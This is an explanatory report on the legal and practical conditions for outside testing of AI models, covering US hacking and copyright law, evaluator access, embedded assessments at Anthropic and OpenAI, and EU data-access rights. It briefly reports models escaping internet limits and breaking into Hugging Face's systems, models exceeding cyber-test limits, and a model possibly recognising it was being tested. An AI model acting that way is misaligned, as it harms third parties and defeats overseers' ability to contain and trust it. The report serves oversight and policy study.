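Anthropic's current policy is somewhat more lenient toward testers whose questions trigger the company's filters. A blocked request does not by itself count as a violation, and people may probe safeguards if they get permission first. Permission removes most of the contractual risk, but asking for it takes time and alerts the company to a test that the researcher may have wanted to run unannounced.

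OpenAI acknowledges in *Trusted access for cyber* that its restrictions "have historically created friction for good-faith work." In response, it offers trusted access programs, which help only the users it approves. HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programs, has published a standard safe harbor that any developer can adopt.

### Could a test count as hacking?

Besides contract claims, outside testers can face legal risks under copyright law and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) has chapters on both. The act forbids accessing a computer without authorization or beyond what the authorization allows. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue.

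For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms counted as accessing it without authorization, which can be a federal crime. Two court decisions have made it much less likely that a tester commits this crime by violating a usage policy.

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fake profiles on hiring websites to see whether the sites' algorithms discriminated against some applicants. The sites' terms banned fake profiles. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., concluded that breaking such terms was not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and dismissed the case as moot, because the researchers' plan wouldn't have violated the act.

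In 2021, the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not violated the act, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down. On that view, a customer with a working account is allowed in, even if the company dislikes the questions they ask.

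The Court didn't decide whether a contract alone can make access unauthorized or whether that takes a technical barrier. In 2016 the federal appeals court that covers California held that a company, Power Ventures, had violated the act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. A banned tester who returns through a new account is therefore taking a greater risk than a customer who sends a forbidden prompt from a valid account.

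In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, according to the news site CyberScoop. The department's definition covers people who test a system solely to find or fix a security flaw, take care to avoid harm and use the results mainly to improve security or safety. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue, and a later administration could withdraw it. Much AI testing also has little to do with security, so the policy may not protect a researcher who checks a chatbot for racial bias or false medical advice.

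### What did the Copyright Office decide?

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can exempt particular activities. In the 2024 round, researchers sought an exemption for testing the trustworthiness of AI. Klyman and colleagues note that Senator Mark Warner and a section of the Justice Department supported them.

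The Librarian refused the exemption, but mostly for reasons that favored the researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which welcomes the outcome as a success for the Hacking Policy Council's lobbying, says the Copyright Office considered three common practices: prompting a model to get past its guardrails, opening a new account after a ban, and bypassing rate limits. The Office concluded that none of them counts as circumvention under Section 1201, so it saw no need to exempt them.

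An exemption would have protected testers under Section 1201 even if a court later decided that a prompt could bypass an access control. A judge would probably take the Copyright Office's interpretation of the law seriously but could reject it. The interpretation also covers only certain practices. Someone who breaks encryption to study a model for bias may still violate Section 1201, because the existing exemption covers only security research.

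The opinion doesn't change anyone's contract, either. The Office found that opening a new account after a ban doesn't violate Section 1201, but Anthropic's policy still forbids it, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act might too.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization. Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026), in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, consider its definitions overbroad, like those in the two US laws, because as written they cover much good-faith research. Unlike the US laws, the act doesn't give companies a right to sue, which helps testers. A company that wanted money from a British tester would have to rely on other law, mainly contract.

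### Which disputes have reached a court?

The closest precedent is X Corp.'s 2023 lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had published critical reports about hate speech on the social media platform X, formerly Twitter. X Corp. claimed that CCDH had broken the platform's terms by collecting posts automatically and had cost the company tens of millions of dollars as advertisers left.

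A federal judge in California dismissed *X Corp. v. CCDH* in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the Center for Countering Digital Hate for its speech. The judge ruled that X could not use a contract claim to recover what it lost when advertisers reacted to the group's reports. X appealed.

The same reasoning would help an AI tester, because most of a developer's losses from a critical study would also come from readers' reactions to it. But the protection is far from complete. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts. The judge also relied partly on a California law against lawsuits that target speech, and not every state has such a law. CCDH had to defend itself for about eight months before it won, and a freelancer in its position might have taken the report down in the first week.

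OpenAI came closest to accusing a tester of hacking in its dispute with *The New York Times*. The newspaper had sued OpenAI over copyright, using text from ChatGPT as evidence. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case and alleged that the newspaper's research into the model amounted to hacking. Longpre and colleagues cite this as a sign that the risk is real. But OpenAI made the allegation while defending itself, and in 2025 the judge let the main copyright claims go ahead.

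### How do legal threats affect security researchers?

Companies were threatening researchers with legal action long before chatbots existed. In 2001, a group at Princeton withdrew an accepted paper after the recording industry threatened the group under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Industry groups later argued that there was only anecdotal evidence of a chilling effect. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues set out to collect systematic evidence in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017).

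The first test was whether companies would let researchers examine their products. Two professors and two independent researchers, all with good reputations, emailed 75 makers of consumer electronics and software for permission to look for security flaws in one product from each. About half of the emails mentioned the copyright act. If a company didn't answer, three of the four researchers followed up with a letter to its lawyers.

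Only 15 companies gave permission. Another five refused, 39 never replied, and the remaining exchanges ended without a clear answer. The professors got permission much more often than the independent researchers. After the study excluded companies that might never have received the request and those that had insisted on a phone call, 13 of 33 companies had given permission to the professors and 2 of 20 to the independents. That gap is unlikely to have arisen by chance (p = 0.028). Mentioning the copyright act made no statistically significant difference.

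Permission usually came with conditions. Twelve of the 15 companies wanted advance warning of any findings, and four wanted editorial control over the published report.

Two researchers who had agreed to send the study's requests withdrew because they feared retribution from companies they dealt with, some of which funded their work.

The second part was a survey. The team invited 1,369 people from security mailing lists, and 110 vulnerability researchers completed it.

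| Response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Had feared legal action over their research | 49% |
| Had avoided a target because of legal concerns | Over 38% |
| Had received a legal threat | 22% |
| Someone had sued them | Just under 2% (two people) |

The survey listed legal concerns alongside four other reasons for avoiding a target, such as a lack of data or computing power, to avoid leading respondents. They were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with the legal reason as with the others. But opinion was polarized, with 40 people strongly disagreeing that legal concerns had ever deterred them.

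Only 8 percent of those invited completed the survey, so the percentages could easily be too high or too low. People who had run into legal trouble may have been keener to answer, although the invitation referred only to "challenges" and not to law. But people who had left the field after a threat were less likely to be on the mailing lists.

Newer evidence suggests the fear has outlasted the legal reforms. Pisaniello and colleagues heard from dozens of computer science researchers in the United States and Britain, and from lawyers and other professionals who had helped thousands more. Participants named contract law as a risk far more often than any other area of law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the copyright act. Some had abandoned projects or kept known flaws to themselves. The study was qualitative, so it can't show how common those reactions are.

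### Do these findings apply to AI testing?

The difference between professors and independent researchers probably carries over to AI, because it depends on reputation and access to an institution's lawyers. But one participant told Pisaniello and colleagues that university lawyers are there to protect the university, and researchers who had worked in both academia and industry generally felt safer in industry.

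The percentages apply less well to AI testing. The survey predates *Van Buren*, the Justice Department's policy and the Copyright Office's opinion, all of which reduced the legal risk. AI companies also sell access to their models and invite some outsiders to test them, whereas many of the electronics makers had never considered whether to allow outside testing.

AI testers are more exposed than security researchers in one respect, because those who test a model through an API need the developer's cooperation for every question. A security researcher can buy a router and examine it for years, even if the manufacturer objects. An AI developer can end the research by closing the tester's account, so it has less reason to sue.

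### Is the fear of lawsuits overstated?

The legal risk is probably small for most testers, and the survey allows a rough estimate of it. If the 110 respondents had each completed ten projects (an invented number), two lawsuits would make the risk about 0.2 percent per project. With a loss of $100,000 per lawsuit, the expected cost would be around $180 per project, far below the $5,000 in the earlier example of the reporter, which assumed a 5 percent chance of the same loss.

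The risk of losing an account could easily matter more than the risk of a lawsuit. Suppose a tester has a 5 percent chance of a ban that would cost $20,000 in interrupted work. The expected cost is $1,000, more than five times that of the lawsuit. These figures are also invented, and nobody has published the real rate of bans. A ban also stops a researcher's other projects that use the same model, so the researcher can lose much more than the test that led to it.

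The lack of lawsuits is also weaker evidence of legal safety than it looks. Many people give in when threatened, so their cases never reach court. Under OpenAI's terms for individuals, most disputes go to private arbitration, which the public might never hear about. Under the same terms, OpenAI doesn't waive its right to enforce a rule later by not enforcing it now. The riskiest tests may be missing from the record because nobody ran them. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who waited for others to go first, or who chose milder subjects such as text instead of images.

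Legal risk may deter some outside testers even though a large amount of red teaming is published. Klyman and colleagues argue that labs with direct connections to the companies do much of this work, and that less connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. Their explanation is plausible and fits the 2017 results, but they don't count the tests that researchers decided not to run.

Many legal threats turn out to be weak. One lawyer told Pisaniello and colleagues that appearing on a researcher's behalf was often enough to make a company back off. *Security Research Threats*, the disclose.io project's public list of such cases, advises that dealing with a company that has a well-managed disclosure program will "almost never lead to legal action." But a researcher who gets a threatening letter doesn't know that it will come to nothing, and one former graduate student recalled being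 too frightened to eat after receiving one.

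## What can evaluators do when a company invites them in?

An invited evaluator avoids some risks and expenses that other testers face. The company knows about the tests in advance, so the evaluator is unlikely to lose an account for sending a forbidden prompt. The company often pays for the computing, and the evaluator may also be able to examine a model before the public does. But the company decides whom to invite, how long they have, what they see and how much they may publish.

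### Testing a model before release

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of invited work. Some outside groups run their own tests on early versions of a model, others review the company's methods, and experts in fields such as biology try the model on realistic tasks and rate how helpful it is. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI let some groups test versions with weaker safeguards and let several read the model's raw reasoning.

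Evaluators can review a company's methods when they can't repeat its tests themselves. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few others have the equipment to do this, so OpenAI asked outside groups to critique its approach and results, and changed the training process in response.

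OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts with these evaluators. The evaluators need the company's written approval before they publish. Their duty of confidentiality covers the outputs of unreleased models, their own work for OpenAI and the contract's terms. It lasts two years, or longer for trade secrets. One excerpt exempts noncommercial research on the publicly available version, but an early version may remain confidential even after a later one goes on sale. Without permission, an evaluator who found something alarming in an early version could not report it publicly or describe the clause that prevented them from doing so.

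OpenAI says it checks evaluators' drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and the one documented edit is minor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, helped review the gpt-oss tests. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI asked it to delete a reference to an earlier draft of the company's paper, because OpenAI treats such drafts as confidential. METR had used the draft to discuss how OpenAI responded to one of its recommendations. The deletion didn't change METR's conclusions, but it removed some of the evidence readers could have used to check them. Outsiders can't tell how often evaluators soften their drafts before submitting them.

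Evaluators also have to work to keep a company's secrets. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the company but leaves fewer colleagues who can spot a mistake.

### What does each level of access reveal?

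The January 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. The company's information can cover the training data, how it runs the model, its own test results, and its safeguards. The paper combines the three parts into three access levels.

| Level | Model access | Main information from the company | Time | What evaluators can detect |
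|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box, including the model's reasoning, versions that don't refuse requests, and the option to switch off filters | Topics in the training data, standing instructions to the model, statements about internal test results, performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Obvious weaknesses, and whether the model can't do a task or won't |
| 2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds detailed test methods and the settings the model runs with | At least 20 business days | A more accurate upper limit on dangerous abilities, and some hidden behavior |
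| 3 | White-box: adds the model's internal calculations and full access to filters | Adds full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Abilities and behavior that questions alone can miss entirely |

At the first level, an evaluator can only ask the model questions and read its answers, so the results depend on thinking of the right questions. This is a poor way to find a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, because there are far too many possible inputs to search.

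At the second level, evaluators can fine-tune the model, which can bring out hidden abilities without the need to find a clever prompt. At the third level, they can also read the numbers the model computes as it processes text, and change them to see what happens. Some of these numbers may correspond to concepts such as lying, which could help expose a model that deliberately does badly on a test.

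One kind of access can only partly make up for the lack of another. Log-probabilities reduce the number of trials evaluators need, which makes up for some lost time. But complete information about the training data won't make a backdoor easy to find for someone who can only ask the model questions, and evaluators with a few days can't make much use of a thousand pages of internal results.

The evidence for white-box testing comes from models that anyone can download. When the paper appeared, no outside evaluator had tried these methods on a leading company's closed model, so the value of the third level was partly a prediction. The researchers thought companies could already offer the second level, and that existing safeguards could mostly contain the security risks.

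### A week with Claude Sonnet 4.5

Companies have often provided less than the lowest level requires. Charnock and colleagues report that two evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in 2025. The lowest level calls for at least 20 business days, or about four weeks.

A week is enough to run an existing test if the evaluator has enough staff. The hypothetical agent test priced earlier, with 3,000 attempts, would take about 25 hours of computing at commercial limits and about 200 hours of staff time, which is one working week for five people or five weeks for one. According to the researchers, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests.

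Sonnet 4.5 had low rates of deception in testing, but Apollo Research raised the concern that the model might have recognized it was being tested. A model that behaves well only for examiners can get the same score as an honest one. Telling them apart could require new tests or a careful reading of the company's own test records, both of which take time.

Companies have a reason to hurry, though. New Fable models arrive less than three months apart, so a four-week evaluation would take up about a third of the time between releases. The model may also change during the evaluation, and the results would then apply to a version that nobody will use.

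### What does the EU's code require?

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). The Code's 2025 text lets a company skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one it has already assessed and at least as safe, or if the company searched early and could not appoint a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the company must still allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

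The exception for a failed search could matter more if evaluating models remains expensive. When few organizations can afford to do it, companies can more often say truthfully that no evaluator was available.

The Code also requires "appropriate" access, information and time, but leaves most details open. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and they match their three levels to these standards. Leaving the details open is useful because a small update to an old model needs less examination than a model with new abilities, and testing methods change quickly. But "best practice" means whatever developers generally accept, so companies can keep the standard low if they all give evaluators little.

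Time is the exception, because the Code treats a specific period, 20 business days, as appropriate for most evaluations. An evaluator given only a week can cite that figure, but one denied log-probabilities has to argue about what the state of the art is. The researchers present their levels as an interpretation of the Code, and regulators could read it differently.

### Why move evaluators inside the company?

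Testing a finished model can't show what happened while the company was building it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened well before outsiders usually test a model. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every AI agent its staff use and who responds to an alarm.

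An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. Charnock, Williams and colleagues count two early trials in 2026. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

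The March trial is good evidence that an embedded evaluator can find real flaws, since one person did so in three weeks. The work at OpenAI shows that calling an evaluator "embedded" guarantees little.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive such access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors.

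### How do the agreements compare?

Three of the arrangements are similar enough to set side by side.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Employee-like access for risk assessments | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone could detect it | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior |
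| Control over publication | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| What readers can learn about the limits | Whether redactions affected the findings | How redactions affected the conclusions | What access Transluce asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected the conclusions |

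METR and Apollo Research each have six people on these projects. METR's staff got company equipment and desks at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited publishing rights.

OpenAI gave each assessor a narrower task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes work on four questions: whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it.

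*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement of the other two tasks. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of OpenAI's models, so outsiders are beginning to use the kind of methods that nobody had tried on a closed model as of January. But Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

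#### Redaction and delay

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the most consequential restriction, which is that Transluce's staff may publish results only on released models, even though they will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Risks from internal models are one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a serious finding could still reach people with power over the company. The public would have to wait until OpenAI released the model, or might never learn of the finding.

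Apollo Research may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing one engineer's mistaken remark as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that may be hard to obtain otherwise.

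OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A short delay is standard in computer security, where it gives a company time to fix a flaw before criminals learn of it. A delay is harder to justify when the finding describes the company's conduct rather than an exploitable weakness.

In the only long embedded assessment with published results so far, METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to late October to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details it removed could help competitors develop AI faster.

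METR could still publish its main conclusion. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised it. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what METR thinks and roughly where the gaps are, but have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

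Redaction mattered much less in an earlier exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. Two reports can't establish a trend, but evaluators with deeper access see more secrets, so a company has more to remove from the report.

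#### Who pays, and how does it end?

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace. METR, which is funded by donations, took no money from Anthropic for its study of research speed, but it used free tokens, mostly for data analysis. OpenAI's general policy in 2025 was to offer every outside assessor payment that did not depend on the results, and some declined it.

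Refusing payment helps an evaluator stay independent, but someone else then has to pay for the work. The study at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, or about 1,100 hours. At the $75 an hour assumed earlier for staff time, that is $82,500, and specialists who can do this work probably cost more. At the same rate, Apollo Research's six people would cost about $310,000 if they worked full-time for four months. A university group or a newsroom could rarely afford that, even if a company invited it.

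The pilots at OpenAI have scheduled end dates. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with broader access in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while its next invitation is still under discussion. If they disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. This is a better route than ordinary ChatGPT users have, since they must appeal to customer support. But the committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and no outside authority can order OpenAI to provide access. Mandatory audits, which Illinois has adopted for large developers, would shift some of that power away from OpenAI.

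### Why do companies limit access?

Companies' strongest reason for limiting evaluators' access is security. Evaluators who work with a model that never refuses could use it for a cyberattack or leak the methods that defeat its safeguards. Even log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. Evaluators who visit several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

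OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two of its outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of a cybersecurity test. The testers' configurations and controls had not been enough to contain the newest models. This supports strict rules about where and how evaluators run dangerous tests, but it doesn't justify restricting what they may later write about those tests.

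Embedding can reduce some security risks because the evaluators use the company's own machines in its building. But people working in an office also come across secrets unrelated to their task. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take away and requiring a waiting period before they join a competitor. They also mention the concern that evaluators might uncover misconduct and expose the company to lawsuits or bad publicity.

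The other constraint is staff time. Somebody has to negotiate the contract, set up the accounts, answer questions and review the report, and the people who can do this usually have other safety work. A dedicated contact person and a standard contract would reduce the burden.

Anthropic argues that evaluators let the public benefit from information the company can't release because criminals could use it or because it is commercially sensitive. That is a reasonable case for embedding evaluators, but it works only if readers have grounds to trust their judgment. Who the evaluators are matters more as the company removes more of the evidence.

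### What do critics object to?

Critics of OpenAI's program say that it provides much less than Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Evaluators who have to request each document can ask only for those they know exist. Von Arx values interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing."

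Transluce largely agrees about the facts, saying in its announcement that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of assessors, since nobody forced OpenAI to accept them, but concludes that the pilots don't fulfill Altman's pledge.

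Anthropic has been criticized for its choice of evaluator as well as for the access it gives. In September, before Anthropic announced its terms, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argued that METR is not a meaningful check. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people for the task, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

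METR's later report answers part of this objection. In it, METR published a finding that added to public worry about AI companies automating their own research, and disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence. An evaluator that wanted only to please the company would probably have done neither. But the report gave METR no power over Anthropic. Bank examiners, whom Amodei cited as a precedent, work for a regulator, and a bank can't make them leave.

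For embedded evaluators, Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous access, detailed public reports at least every three months and a narrow right to redact. They also want companies to give evaluators any information they request or a specific reason for refusing. The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for outside evaluations, has also endorsed embedding and set minimum conditions for it to be credible. By these recommendations, a six-week pilot is only a start, and a right to redact any non-public information is too broad.

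### What happened to OpenAI's three researchers?

Evaluators also depend on what employees feel able to tell them. Around the end of September, OpenAI fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI told *The Wall Street Journal* that the researchers had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). Bloomberg reported that some of the information was about the design of OpenAI's infrastructure.

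When Nolan's article appeared on October 5, the researchers had not commented publicly on the allegation, and OpenAI had not named the organization. Korbak did say that he had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, so his job had included giving an outside evaluator information with the company's approval. That makes it plausible that permitted and forbidden sharing were hard to tell apart, but it doesn't show what he or the others shared, or whether they had permission.

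Representative Greg Casar said it looked as though OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals show the dangers of self-policing. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had acted fairly, but pointed out that California law generally protects whistleblowers who report internally or to the government, not those who go to private groups.

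If Bullock is right, an employee who takes a concern to an outside evaluator without approval has little legal protection, even if the company invited that evaluator in. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research gives employees an approved way to speak to the assessors, but not a private one. The company keeps a list of employees who may speak to them. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

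## What has the European right to platform data delivered?

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from the largest online platforms and search engines in the European Union, whereas evaluators invited in by a company can see only what it agrees to show them. Some researchers have obtained public data, such as posts in bulk, though often only after long disputes. By mid-September 2026, more than ten months after applications opened, regulators had approved no requests for non-public data.

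The Act's strictest rules cover services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that the companies that run these services must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" their services create, including through their algorithms. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health or children. Researchers may use Article 40 only to study such risks in the EU or to check what the companies do about them.

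### Why does the right matter for AI?

Recommendation algorithms choose much of what people see on services such as TikTok and YouTube. An outsider can open an account and record what the algorithm recommends, but only the company knows what everyone else saw and when it changed the algorithm.

That gap has already distorted research. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint project between Meta and two dozen prominent researchers around the 2020 US election. Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms because of the election, and the published research didn't disclose this. A later independent study found that the project had made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally were. Article 40 applicants can ask for a log of such changes.

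The right will soon cover a chatbot too. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that this was a first for an AI chatbot. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU and has until the end of December to comply, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

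The Act has no category for AI services, so the Commission had to fit ChatGPT into an existing one. Lawyers had disagreed about whether a service that writes answers rather than just listing links is a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it is. At the time, ChatGPT's search feature alone had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU.

Researchers might ask OpenAI how ChatGPT chooses its sources on election questions, or request the results of tests the company ran before releasing a feature. Nobody has yet established what such requests can cover. Because the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, OpenAI could argue that the right doesn't cover data about the model's training or its non-search uses.

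### What is the difference between public and non-public data?

Article 40 contains two separate rights, in its paragraphs 12 and 4.

| | Public data: Article 40(12) | Non-public data: Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Public posts, through an API or a searchable library | What individual users saw, moderation records, results of tests on new features |
| Who can qualify | Researchers independent of commercial interests, with or without a research institution | Researchers at universities and other research organizations, including some civil society groups |
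| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base |
| Time allowed | "Without undue delay" | 80 working days for the regulator's decision, which it can extend |
| Available since | February 2024 | October 2025 |

Neither right depends on where the researcher lives. A freelance journalist can apply for public data but can't get non-public data without joining a research organization.

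The distinction matters especially for ChatGPT because most of its answers appear in private conversations. Researchers have no equivalent of a public feed to download, so they will probably need the harder of the two routes.

### How have platforms handled requests for public data?

Platforms design their own application forms for public data. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 questions on Snap's form and 55 on Meta's, which also asked for a phone number and date of birth. Some platforms rejected researchers for living outside the EU, although the Act doesn't require them to live there. Others stalled by repeatedly asking applicants to narrow their project. Researchers who got access reported faulty data, which they noticed by comparing it with the same posts collected directly from the website.

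Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, questioned 116 researchers for its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Of the 27 who had applied to a platform's own access program, two had received all the data they asked for, 16 had received part of it and nine had received none. This is a small group, and the survey spread by word of mouth among interested researchers, but the results suggest that applicants usually get only part of the data they request.

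X was much stricter. The European Commission found that X accepted only 4.7 percent of requests, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026).

#### The fine against X

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) attributes €40 million of that to researcher access. The Commission's objections included X's narrow view of who counts as a researcher, its poor review of applications and its limits on how much data researchers could use.

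X had 90 working days to fix the problem (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). X's first proposals were inadequate, but the Commission accepted a revised set on July 15, 2026. In *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, Samuel (2026) considers this a victory only if the changes last.

By then, the duty to share public data had existed for 29 months. Enforcement made X promise changes, but a doctoral student who applied for data in the first month could have spent most of their degree waiting for those changes.

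#### The court case over Hungary's election

Researchers can also sue, and one group has won. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin nonprofit, sued X twice with help from the Society for Civil Rights, a legal charity. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues work for these two groups, so their account comes from the winning side.

The first case concerned research on elections in Germany. DRI asked for an emergency order and lost because it had waited too long to sue. German courts expect people who claim urgency to act within a month or two, and DRI had spent time corresponding with X.

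For its next project, on Hungary's 2026 election, DRI set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused. The lower court in Berlin ruled that the case didn't belong in Germany. On February 17, 2026, the appeals court disagreed and ordered X to provide the data through June 30 without X's usual quotas. It treated the refusal as a civil wrong, so DRI could sue in Germany. It also rejected X's arguments that only individuals can be researchers and that DRI was too political to qualify.

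Being able to sue in their home country matters to researchers because X and most other large platforms have their EU base in Ireland, where lawsuits are expensive and losing one can be ruinous. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues say few research projects could afford to sue there.

The ruling doesn't bind other German courts, however, or courts in other countries. In October 2026 Peers still listed private lawsuits under the Act as a question EU case law had not settled. DRI also had support from the Society for Civil Rights and a commercial law firm, and got its order less than two months before the vote.

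### How does a researcher apply for non-public data?

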